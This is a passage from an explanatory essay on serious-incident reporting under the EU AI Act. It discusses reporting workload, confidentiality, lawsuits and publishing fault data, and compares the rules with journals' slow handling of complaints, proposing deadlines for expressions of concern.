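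Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total. The workload depends on what officials do with the reports. Reading 20,000 of them for half an hour each would occupy about six people for a year, which a large regulator could manage, but investigating them all would be impossible. A sensible compromise would be for companies to report serious harms quickly and individually, and near misses as regular totals. The code already lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report.

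Companies may also fear that a report will expose trade secrets, help attackers or serve as evidence against them in court. Reports go to officials, not the public, and the code allows companies to remove information where other EU laws require it. The Commission has said that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this doesn't prevent lawsuits over the incident itself.

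Secrecy can also do harm, because another developer's system may have the same fault and the developer may never hear about it. Regulators could publish the dates, the type of fault and the number of people affected, but withhold the details of how to exploit the fault. Those facts would be of little use to an attacker once the company has fixed a hosted model.

### Journals have no equivalent deadline

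A journal that takes four years over a complaint may be ignoring COPE's advice, but it hasn't missed a deadline.

The AI rules avoid the COPE chair's objection to a fixed limit by setting a deadline only for the first report, which the company can complete later. Journals could do the same with expressions of concern. If a complaint was credible and the editor couldn't resolve it within, say, 60 days, the journal would have to publish a notice that the paper was under investigation. Some sound papers would carry a notice for a while, so the journal would also need to remove it promptly after clearing a paper.
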